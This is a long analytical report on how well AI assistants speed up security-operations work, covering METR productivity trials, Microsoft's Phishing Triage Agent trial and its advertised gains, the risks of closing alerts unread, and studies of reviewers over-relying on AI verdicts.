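A2 and A3 do seem to have worked faster with the assistant. The recorded times include interruptions and their estimates did not, so the comparison if anything understates the time saved. A5's figures are hard to interpret without knowing which cases A5 brought to the assistant. If they were mostly complex, the assistant saved little or no time, apart from any saving that interruptions may hide. If they were routine, they took more than twice as long as A5 thought they would by hand. A5 still reported saving 10 minutes a ticket, and the 30% at the lower end of the researchers' range appears to be based on that impression.

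The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. They may have picked those it handled well, which tend to be repetitive tickets they could also have closed quickly by hand. If so, the median for those tickets can't be compared with an estimate for a typical ticket.

In an earlier test of the same assistant, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed eight real tickets, processing each once by hand and once with AI. They alternated the order because a case is faster to solve the second time. They report that AI cut the time by about 40% on average, which matches the average for the seven tickets on which AI was faster. The average for all eight is 30%, because one ticket took 43% longer with AI. The researchers attribute the delay to a difficult piece of decoding, which whoever handled the ticket first would have had to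 work out.

The order in which the researchers worked strongly affected the result. On the four tickets they did first by hand, the total time fell from 63 minutes 34 seconds to 27 minutes 45 seconds with AI, a cut of 56%. On the four they did first with AI, the total was 39 minutes 56 seconds with AI and 41 minutes 34 seconds by hand, a difference of 4%. The researchers already knew each ticket on the second attempt, which inflates the first figure and depresses the second. First attempts took 37% less time with AI than by hand. Comparing only these removes the problem, although it means comparing different tickets. The 37% estimate is plausible and agrees with what the analysts later said, but it comes from eight tickets processed by the two people who had built the tool.

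Ndichu and colleagues propose a simple ratio, net investigation velocity, that could make such measurements more consistent:

NIV = T_manual / (T_infer + T_verify + T_switch + T_residual)

The top line is the time a case takes by hand. The bottom line adds up the time spent waiting for the model, checking its answer, switching between tasks and doing the remaining work. A ratio above 1 means AI has made the work faster. Suppose a case takes 15 minutes by hand. With AI, the analyst waits 3 minutes, checks for 4, loses 1 to switching and spends 3 on the rest, for a total of 11 minutes and a ratio of about 1.4. If proper checking takes 8 minutes instead of 4, the total is 15 minutes and the gain disappears. If the analyst doesn't check at all, the ratio rises to about 2.1. Skipping the check is the easiest way to raise the ratio, so the ratio needs a measure of accuracy beside it.

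### Felt and measured speed

People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The best-known demonstration is an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). In a later report on a survey, METR (2026) says the developers overestimated AI's effect by an average of 40 percentage points, which means they believed AI had made them about a fifth faster.

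The slowdown finding is out of date, because AI coding tools have improved a great deal since early 2025 and METR's later results lean toward a speedup. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

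METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment left out the people and tasks AI helped most. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove others away. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

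The lasting lesson for security is that people can greatly overestimate the time AI saves them, as the novices in the Security Copilot trial also did. An error of 40 points would reduce the university analysts' reported savings of 40–50% to little or nothing. Their error is probably smaller, because tier 1 analysts handle many similar tickets and have a fair idea of how long one takes, whereas developers' tasks vary and can last for hours. Recorded times also support the estimates of two of the three analysts. Still, the estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether the true saving is 30% or 50%, or for ruling out 15%.

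Security teams may also face METR's recruitment problem. By the end of the university study, analyst A2 no longer worked tickets without the assistant. The longer SOCs wait, the harder it may be to arrange a fair comparison with unaided work. The university researchers had already judged a controlled experiment infeasible because they did not want to disrupt the SOC's work.

### What practitioners and buyers report

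Interviews can explain why a gain in a trial might shrink in practice, though they can't measure the shrinkage. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations who had used language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. Each proposed uses for the technology and rated their value and feasibility.

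The participants valued the models most for language tasks, such as drafting incident reports and summarising news of current threats. This fits the Security Copilot trial, where professionals gained most on written summaries. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report writing when the engineer was interviewed and later adopted it for everyday use. Most participants did not think the models were ready for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Exceptions included a company of more than 150,000 employees that had automated part of its response to logins from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

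Participants mainly attributed poor results to missing context. One manager's model kept flagging routine backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. The university's assistant had the same difficulty with students' private servers. Participants mostly blamed their own organisations, where security products did not work well together and nobody had connected the model to the information it needed. A prepared exercise avoids this problem because the researchers have already gathered the relevant records in one place.

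Nearly all the practitioners suggested having the model look up the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one said that their SOC did this. They rated over-reliance as the greatest risk and feared it would lead to missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

These are opinions, and some are probably out of date. Thurner and colleagues interviewed participants between January 2025 and April 2026, and asked mainly about general chatbots rather than specialised security products. A participant who judged incident analysis infeasible in early 2025 had used much weaker models than those available now. But poor records and badly connected systems will probably last longer than the models' limitations. The sample leaned towards people interested in language models, so unfamiliarity can't explain the participants' doubts.

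Surveys commissioned by vendors reach far more people, but respondents often can't know the answers. Most organisations using AI told Prophet Security that it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. To answer, a manager has to estimate how long investigations would have taken without the tool. Few SOCs have the records to check, and someone who approved the purchase has a reason to remember the old process as slow. Asking only current users also leaves out organisations that tried a tool and gave it up.

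Surveys by groups with no product to sell may also overstate AI's gains. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, 349 technical workers told METR that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that such answers may not match reality. Public surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, it notes, though it can't say how large the gap would be for the same people and tasks.

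### Faster work and the next queue

Even if the time savings are real and accuracy holds, an organisation may be no better protected if work piles up at the next step. Software development provides an example. O'Reilly describes an analysis by CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code changes. It covered 28 million automated runs across thousands of teams. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput on its main branch, the shared version of the code it prepares for release, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

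The developers were evidently producing more code, and testing had become a bottleneck. A few very active teams could account for much of the 59%, while the 7% describes the median team, which weakens the comparison. CircleCI's data also can't show that AI caused the change. But for the median team, a study that counted only how much code developers wrote would have shown progress while less of it reached the main branch.

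A SOC has the same structure. If tier 1 handles 100 alerts a day and passes 10 to tier 2, which can investigate 12, tier 2 keeps up. If an AI assistant then halves the time tier 1 spends on each alert, tier 1 can handle 200 a day and pass on 20. Tier 2 can still investigate only 12, so its backlog grows by 8 cases a day and reaches 40 after a working week. An attack that tier 1 correctly recognises on Friday then waits more than three working days for an investigator. The SOC is still better off than if nobody had opened the alert, but by much less than the doubling of tier 1's throughput suggests.

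Tier 2 staff could also use AI, and the Dropzone study suggests it would speed up their investigations. But some later steps depend less on analysis. After the database break-in at the Illinois supercomputing centre, forensic investigators waited more than a month for a copy of the compromised machine. A faster verdict on the alert would not have produced the copy sooner. Other steps need a system's owner to agree to disconnect it, or an engineer to find time to repair it.

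Skill can also be a bottleneck. O'Reilly cites a Harvard Business School study in which 78 workers used AI on tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone about equally to come up with ideas, but people whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work. In the Copilot trial, novices with AI outscored unaided professionals on questions about an attack. The Harvard result is a reason to doubt that the same novices could contain the attack equally well. Testing this would require a study that follows cases from the first alert until someone removes the attacker, and counts the attacks in which no one does.

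## Where the largest measured gain comes from

The headline result of Microsoft's trial of its Phishing Triage Agent is that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. That figure is a calculation that assumes the agent makes no mistakes and nobody reads the emails it judges harmless. In the trial itself, analysts read every email. The published averages imply that those with the agent found only 10–20% more attacks per minute, a difference that may be due to chance. James Bono, the Microsoft researcher who ran the trial, also planted mistakes in the agent's work, so the trial provides evidence on missed attacks that the company's other trials lack.

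### How the trial worked

Many organisations ask employees to report suspicious emails, and an analyst then decides whether each one is an attack. In most organisations, more than 90% of the reported emails are harmless, according to Microsoft's launch post for the agent, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025). The agent examines the text, links and attachments of each email and gives a verdict with a written explanation. It closes the incident if it judges the email harmless and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can now also sort some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts in the same way.

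In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. Cases that the AI judges harmless are closed without a person looking at them.

Bono began with 93 emails chosen at random from those Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. He then recruited professional analysts from outside the company, divided them at random into three groups, and gave each analyst 25 emails to sort. After he removed 13 analysts who scored below 40%, 167 remained.

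| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Sorted queue | 59 | Emails flagged by the agent first | Nothing |
| Verdicts | 56 | Emails flagged by the agent first | Verdicts, explanations and a statement of the agent's accuracy |

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so the analysts had no mistakes to catch. To create some, Bono relabelled ten of the attacks as harmless and gave each one the explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also relabelled five harmless emails as malicious.

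Each queue of 25 emails contained four attacks that the agent had flagged, one attack that it appeared to have cleared, 19 harmless emails that it had cleared, and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. Its apparent precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples of real mail. He told the analysts in the verdicts group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

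For each email, analysts opened a folder of prepared evidence, including a screenshot, the text, a list of links and images of the linked pages. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Bono ranked them on combined speed and accuracy and paid the top tenth $85, while anyone outside the top 30% who had made an honest effort got $35.

A correct answer earned four points on an attack and one point on a harmless email, because missing an attack is more harmful than flagging a harmless email. Under this scoring, an analyst does best by flagging any email with more than a 20% chance of being an attack. This may be one reason unaided analysts flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared.

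### The formula behind the headline

For unaided analysts, Bono calculates the number of attacks found per minute as

ρ_c = p × TPR_c / [p × T_c,m + (1 − p) × T_c,b]

Here p is the share of emails that are malicious and TPR_c is the analysts' recall, so the numerator is the number of attacks they find per email in the queue. The denominator is the average time they spend on an email, where T_c,m is the time for a malicious email and T_c,b is the time for a harmless one.

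For analysts with the agent, the formula is

ρ_a = π × α / [π × T_a,TP + (1 − π) × T_a,FP]

Here π is the agent's precision and α is the share of correctly flagged attacks that the analyst confirms. T_a,TP is the time an analyst spends on a flagged email that is an attack, and T_a,FP is the time spent on one that is a false alarm. The headline factor is ρ_a divided by ρ_c.

The second formula leaves out the time analysts spent reading the 20 emails in each queue that the agent judged harmless. Bono is calculating what would have happened if the agent had closed those emails.

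Suppose analysts receive 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are attacks. Unaided analysts averaged about 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) They would need 39 hours to read all 1,000 and would catch about 95 attacks, or one every 25 minutes. A flawless agent would flag only the 120 attacks. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, so they would review those 120 in 5.6 hours and confirm about 106, or one every three minutes. By this rough calculation, they would catch attacks nearly 8 times as fast. Bono's factor of 6.5 uses a separate, unpublished time for attacks that the agent flagged correctly.

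The factor depends mostly on the make-up of the queue. If analysts spent the same time on every email and were equally accurate on all of them, the two formulas would reduce to π / p, the agent's precision divided by the share of malicious mail. The published factors are about three-quarters of that ratio in every scenario.

| Scenario | Malicious share | Agent's precision | π / p | Published factor |
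|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless agent, original mix of mail | 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Imperfect agent, original mix | 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Flawless agent, more attacks | 20% | 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Imperfect agent, more attacks | 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The headline figure comes from the top row. Bono calls the bottom row the "pessimistic" scenario, but the 80% precision and recall it assumes are close to what Microsoft found on its larger samples. For an organisation with Microsoft's mix of mail, 5.0 is therefore a better estimate than 6.5. The agent's perfect record on Bono's sample is weak evidence that it is flawless, because the sample contained only 11 attacks. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. It would be even less likely to also avoid any false alarms on the 82 harmless emails, so the agent may be somewhat better than 80% on this kind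 of mail.

In many organisations, attacks make up a smaller share of reported mail than they did here, which raises the factor. Bono's graph of this effect holds the agent's precision fixed as attacks become rarer. But an agent of the same skill would lose precision, so the factor would rise less steeply than the graph shows.

Neither formula includes the agent's recall. Suppose an agent recognised only the 12 most obvious of the 120 attacks and never raised a false alarm. If analysts handled those 12 as they handled flagged attacks in the trial, the formula would still give 6.5, even though the agent had closed the other 108 without an analyst reading them. The factor measures how efficiently analysts use the time they spend reading, so it has to be interpreted alongside a measure of what the agent closed.

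Microsoft's advertising omits most of this. *Agents built into your workflow* (Microsoft, 2025) says analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster", though it mentions that the scenarios were simulated. In a post for a security conference, Microsoft (2026) says analysts "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails" and calls the evidence "independent", although a Microsoft employee ran the trial. The second claim can't be true as worded, because unaided analysts caught 79% of the attacks and even a perfect analyst would have caught only 1.27 times as many.

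The same post and a product page, Microsoft's *Security Copilot*, also advertise triage that is 78% faster. Bono reports no such time saving. If analysts had read only the five flagged emails in each queue, at about 2.8 minutes each, they would have taken 14 minutes instead of the unaided group's 57, a saving of 75%. The 78% figure probably also depends on the assumption that analysts close the unflagged emails without reading them.

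### What sorting and advice each contribute

Bono used the group with a sorted queue and no verdicts to separate two possible sources of the gain. He applied the closing-unread calculation to this group too, counting only the flagged emails at the front of the queue. He attributes 83% of the headline gain to closing emails unread and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. In the other scenarios, closing emails unread accounts for 78–87% of the gain.

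If the split applies to the productivity gain above a baseline of 1, closing alerts before analysts read them would make analysts about 5.6 times as productive, without their knowing that an AI was involved. Adding the agent's verdicts and explanations would raise that to 6.5, which is a useful improvement, but most of the gain would remain without them.

In the trial, analysts who had verdicts but still read everything took 50.5 minutes over the 25 emails, against 56.9 for the unaided group. That 11% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.471). The published error rates imply that both groups caught a little over 80% of attacks. The group with verdicts wrongly flagged about three harmless emails per queue, compared with seven for the unaided group. Advice alone therefore improved precision considerably, but it did not clearly save time or help analysts catch more attacks.

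Analysts with verdicts spent 53% longer on each malicious email, which Bono interprets as a sign that they directed their attention where it was needed. The order of the emails could also explain it. Most of the malicious emails came at the start of their queue, when the analysts were still getting used to the task, while the unaided group saw them at random points. The sorted-queue group had the same order without the verdicts, so its times would help settle the question, but Bono does not report them. If the slow start explains the extra time, experienced users would be faster and the headline factor would be too low.

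The trial also leaves out much of the ordinary work. The unaided analysts averaged 2.3 minutes per email, but triaging a reported email by hand may take up to 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's product documentation. Bono had already collected the evidence for the analysts and paid them partly for speed. Closing emails unread could therefore save far more hours in a real SOC than in the trial. An analyst who spends ten times as long on an email would probably also make fewer mistakes, so the unaided group may be a low baseline for accuracy.

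### Accuracy and the cost in missed attacks

Microsoft also advertises a 77% improvement in accuracy. This refers to the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 for unaided analysts to 0.93 for analysts with an agent that was assumed to be flawless and closed harmless emails before they saw them. The assumption explains why precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00, since analysts who see only real attacks can't raise a false alarm. Recall rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

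On the same assumptions, the agent alone would score 1.00 on every measure. The analysts lowered the result because they dismissed 12% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. With the imperfect agent, the comparison looks like this:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agent alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent closing unread, analysts checking its flags | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

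The analysts' check removed almost half of the agent's false alarms, but it also dismissed one in eight of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. In the queue of 1,000 emails, the analysts would dismiss about 11 false alarms and 12 real attacks. As a way of catching attacks, their check did more harm than good in this trial, though more time with each email might improve their judgement. People are still needed to deal with the attacks that the agent finds.

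Recall, the measure that matters most for security, was 0.70 with the imperfect agent and 0.79 for unaided analysts. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that the agent lowered recall by 4 percentage points (p = 0.497). He concludes that the results "imply no protection costs".

With a p-value that high, the trial gives no clear evidence of a loss, but that is not evidence that there is none, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. According to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is one of the most widespread misreadings of statistics in science.

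The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a loss the trial could have missed. *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* (Altman and Bland, 2011) gives a formula for calculating the standard error from an estimated effect and its p-value. For an effect of −4 points with a p-value of 0.497, the standard error is about 5.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to 7 points better. With 120 attacks in the queue, that range is from 18 more missed attacks to 9 fewer.

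Bono suggests a stricter standard at the start of the paper, where he asks whether recall stays within a narrow band around the manual result, for example ±3 percentage points. Tomek and colleagues explain that to show this, researchers need a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely inside the band. Bono's interval runs from about −14 to +6 points, and his estimate of −4 is also outside the band. Even if the measured difference had been zero, he would have needed about ten times as many analysts to meet the standard.

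Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 points more of the attacks than the other analysts, and they made up 20% of the verdicts group and 31% of the unaided group. That imbalance accounts for about one point of the gap in recall, but adjusting for experience reduces the gap from nine points to four. Bono does not explain the rest of the reduction. The trial's results are compatible with no loss of protection, but its best estimates all point to some loss.

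### Analysts' response to wrong verdicts

The planted errors show directly how analysts behave when the agent is wrong. Each analyst reviewed one attack for which Bono had attributed a false "not malicious" verdict to the agent. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for unaided analysts, a significant difference (p = 0.001). These attacks were no harder than the others, since Bono had reused attacks that appeared elsewhere with correct verdicts, and unaided analysts missed those 18% of the time.

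Each analyst saw one such email, so the result depends on about 26 misses in one group and 9 in the other. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 45 points. Some of it may come from the order of the queue, since the cleared attack appeared in a run of 19 harmless emails. The error rates of the sorted-queue group could separate the effects of the order and the verdict, but Bono does not publish them either. Even so, the difference is strong evidence of over-reliance.

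False "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect. Analysts who saw one wrongly flagged the email 54% of the time, compared with 48% for unaided analysts. Bono concludes that analysts do not simply "rubber stamp" what the agent flags. That may be true, but Bono again treats a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Because there was only one such email per analyst, the false verdicts could still have raised the rate of wrong flags by more than 20 points. Such over-reliance would do less damage, though, because it would only add false alarms.

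### What happens to the emails nobody reads

Bono concludes from the planted errors that emails the agent clears should be closed unread. He argues that showing them to analysts has little benefit, because analysts tend to agree with the agent's decision to clear them, and takes significant time.

We can test this on the 1,000 emails with 120 attacks. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks. It judges the other 880 harmless, but 24 of them are attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to four ways of handling the queue.

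| Procedure | Emails read | Hours | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts read everything | 1,000 | 39 | 95 | 310 |
| Agent closes 880 unread | 120 | 6 | 84 | 13 |
| Analysts read everything and see all verdicts | 1,000 | 32 | 97 | 130 |
| Analysts see verdicts only on flagged emails, and read the rest without them | 1,000 | 41 | 104 | 310 |

The figures are approximate. Bono gives unaided recall as 79% in one place, but his breakdown by type of email implies 82%, which would add about four attacks to the first row.

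Analysts would catch about 13 of the 24 attacks that the agent cleared if they saw its verdict, and about 20 if they didn't. Bono is right that reading cleared emails takes a lot of time, roughly two hours for each additional attack found, compared with four minutes among the flagged emails. But his claim that there is little benefit doesn't fit his own results, because even analysts influenced by the verdict would catch more than half of the missed attacks. The planted errors also support a different remedy, having people read cleared emails without seeing the verdict.

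The estimate of 20 is probably too high, because people find rare things harder to spot. In the trial, one email in five was an attack, but among the 880 cleared emails the share is 2.7%. In the visual search experiment *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 40% of targets when one display in ten contained a target and 58% when half did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises baggage screening studies that found a similar decline when targets appeared in about 2% of trials. Reading an email is a different task, but an analyst who has seen 30 harmless messages in a row may well pay less attention to the next.

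Knowing that an AI has already looked at a case can also change how people judge it, even if they don't see its verdict. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made more false-negative errors when researchers told them an AI had withheld its prediction. The unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial had no reason to think about an AI.

The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Bono chose attacks that the agent had recognised and changed their labels. An attack that deceives the agent may also be more convincing to people. All of this reduces the benefit of reading the cleared emails, with or without the verdict, but the trial cannot show by how much.

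### When closing unread is worthwhile

The value of closing emails unread depends largely on how much of the queue a team would otherwise read. Suppose a team has six hours for the 1,000 emails. Working unaided in random order, it reads about 150 emails, including 18 attacks, and catches 14 of those attacks. With the imperfect agent it catches 84, six times as many. For such a team, the headline fairly describes the benefit. To catch 84 attacks unaided, analysts would have to read almost 90% of the queue, which takes about 35 hours. A team with enough staff to read everything would instead save 33 hours by using the agent, but catch about 11 fewer attacks.

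A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows that efficiency can rise sharply while protection falls. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks with 76 reviews a day. In the automated version, a language model closed alerts it judged benign, isolated the affected machine or account when it was confident of an attack, and left the rest to people. The SOC then contained 17 attacks with 6 reviews a day. Attacks contained per review rose almost sevenfold, close to Microsoft's headline figure, but total attacks contained fell by nearly half. The model acted on its own in many of these cases, so this result and Microsoft's measure different things, but reporting only the gain per review would be just as misleading.

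In Bono's data, analysts confirmed 88% of correctly flagged attacks, and unaided analysts caught 79% of all attacks. These figures imply that a fully staffed team can close unflagged alerts unread and still catch as many attacks as it would unaided if the agent flags about 90% of attacks (0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 0.79).

Some agents fall far short of that. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 network and computer alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Most designs treated a search that found nothing as a reason to close the alert, even when they had searched in the wrong place. The design that sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, dismissed 54% of the attack alerts.

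The researchers then built a stricter system on the same model. One agent plans the search for evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, barely more than the share that were attacks. The test was favourable, because the researchers had designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. But the result suggests that 90% recall is achievable and that the rules for closing an alert matter a lot.

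AI systems can already achieve high recall on phishing if analysts accept more false alarms. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), four AI systems caught between 92% and 98% of phishing emails, but only 65–71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. About half the emails in that test were phishing, judging by the published scores. If the system with the highest recall made errors at the same rates on the queue of 1,000, it would flag about 450 emails, including 118 of the 120 attacks. If analysts confirmed 88% of those 118, they would catch about 103 attacks, compared with 95 unaided, while reading less than half the queue. The SOC would be both faster and better protected, though the speedup would be much smaller than 6.5 times.

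A SOC that closes emails unread will struggle to tell whether its agent reaches 90%. According to the launch post by cristinadagamah, the agent's dashboard shows how many incidents it has handled, how quickly it triaged them, and how many it judged to be real attacks or false alarms. The dashboard counts any attack the agent wrongly clears as a false alarm. Analysts can teach the agent by correcting its mistakes, but if they read only the emails it flags, they will catch the harmless emails it wrongly flagged and will seldom catch the attacks it missed.

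The SOC could read a random sample of the closed emails, but it would need a large one. In 100 closed emails from the example queue, an analyst would expect to find two or three attacks if the agent's recall were 80%, and one or two if it were 90%. Distinguishing 80% recall from 90% would take several hundred emails. At the trial's pace, reading 400 takes 16 hours, nearly half the time that closing emails unread had saved on the whole queue.

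## Whether reviewers still catch errors after seeing an AI's verdict

Having people review cases that an AI has cleared protects an organisation only if those people can still spot what the AI missed. Lawmakers generally assume they can. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) notes that legislation on automated decisions treats a person in the process as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

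Sceptics reply that a person who sees the AI's answer first is no longer an independent check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of human review. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

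High agreement alone does not prove deference, because the officials might have reached the same conclusions on their own. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a better measure, in which researchers record a person's first answer and count how often the person switches to the AI's.

### How dependence changes the joint miss rate

Suppose an attack gets through only if both the AI and a person judge it harmless. The joint miss rate is then

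P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

If the AI misses 20% of attacks and the person independently misses 17%, as unaided analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial, 3.4% of attacks get past both (0.20 × 0.17). Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46%. At that rate, 9.2% get past both, nearly three times as many. If the person always agreed with the AI, 20% would get past both, and the person's review would catch nothing the AI missed.

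This calculation assumes that a flag from either checker is enough to catch an attack. If the person has the final say, attacks that the AI flagged but the person dismissed also count as misses. Analysts in the phishing trial dismissed 12% of the attacks that the AI flagged, so the combined miss rate is 0.20 × 0.46 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 18.8%, barely below the 20% for the AI alone.

Reviewers' errors can depend on the AI's for two reasons. One is deference, where seeing the verdict changes the reviewer's mind. The other is overlap, where an attack convincing enough to fool the AI also fools people who never saw the verdict. Hiding the verdict removes only deference. The phishing trial used relabelled attacks, so it did not measure overlap.

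Gan and Gan propose a way to measure the combined cost of overlap and deference. They score each checker with a standard index of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If two checkers have independent evidence and people use it fully, the squares of their scores add up. In one of their examples, people working alone detect 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives a squared score of 2.71. The AI's squared score is 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96, enough to detect 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If a test finds that people with the AI score lower, the gap shows how much overlap and deference cost, although a bare yes-or-no verdict also loses some information. About 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would give a usable, if rough, estimate.

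### Giving up a right answer

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, looked for over-reliance on AI in two security tasks. They asked 34 people from varied backgrounds to identify phishing emails, and 24 people with computer science training, none of them professional analysts, to identify intrusions in records of network traffic. Each participant judged half the cases alone and half while chatting with a language model, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

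| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: precision | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| Phishing: recall | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Intrusion: precision | 73% | 78% | 100% |
| Intrusion: recall | 59% | 75% | 50% |

People improved on both tasks. On the intrusion task, they caught more attacks with GPT-4 than they or the model caught alone, which is what supporters of human oversight hope for. Practice may explain part of that gain, because everyone did that task alone first. Each person also judged only six emails or four traffic records.

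Participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 14 phishing and 14 intrusion cases. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3 phishing and 5 intrusion cases, and ignored correct advice in 8 phishing and 6 intrusion cases. The low count of harmful switches doesn't show that people resist bad advice, because the AI was seldom wrong. GPT-4's verdict was wrong in 13% of the 48 intrusion sessions, or about six, so participants may have abandoned a right answer in most of the cases where they could have, though six cases are too few to estimate a rate.

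In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the AI's advice were nearly five times higher when it sounded definite. That helps when the AI is right, but it also makes people more likely to follow wrong advice that sounds confident.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

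People seem to defer most when they are unsure. In a small analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Deferring when unsure is often sensible, but if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, reviewers will be most likely to defer when their own judgement is most needed.

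An unsure analyst can also pass the alert to someone else. Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that AI advice makes this less likely. The advice made people less willing to withhold judgement even though it was almost always wrong, and the effect remained when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

Warning people that an AI can be wrong does little to help them catch its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants sorted images by the proportion of dark cells. When the AI's advice was wrong, they made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning had more effect in a later phase, which tested whether people had absorbed the AI's bias. Error rates on the same kind of image were then 24% without the warning, 15%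 with it and 6% for people who had never had the AI.

### When the work passes its tests

A passed test can reassure a reviewer much as a verdict does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

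Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a much better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Skilled programmers did better, but people who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The study didn't include code written by people for comparison, so it can't show how many of the misses came from trust in the AI.

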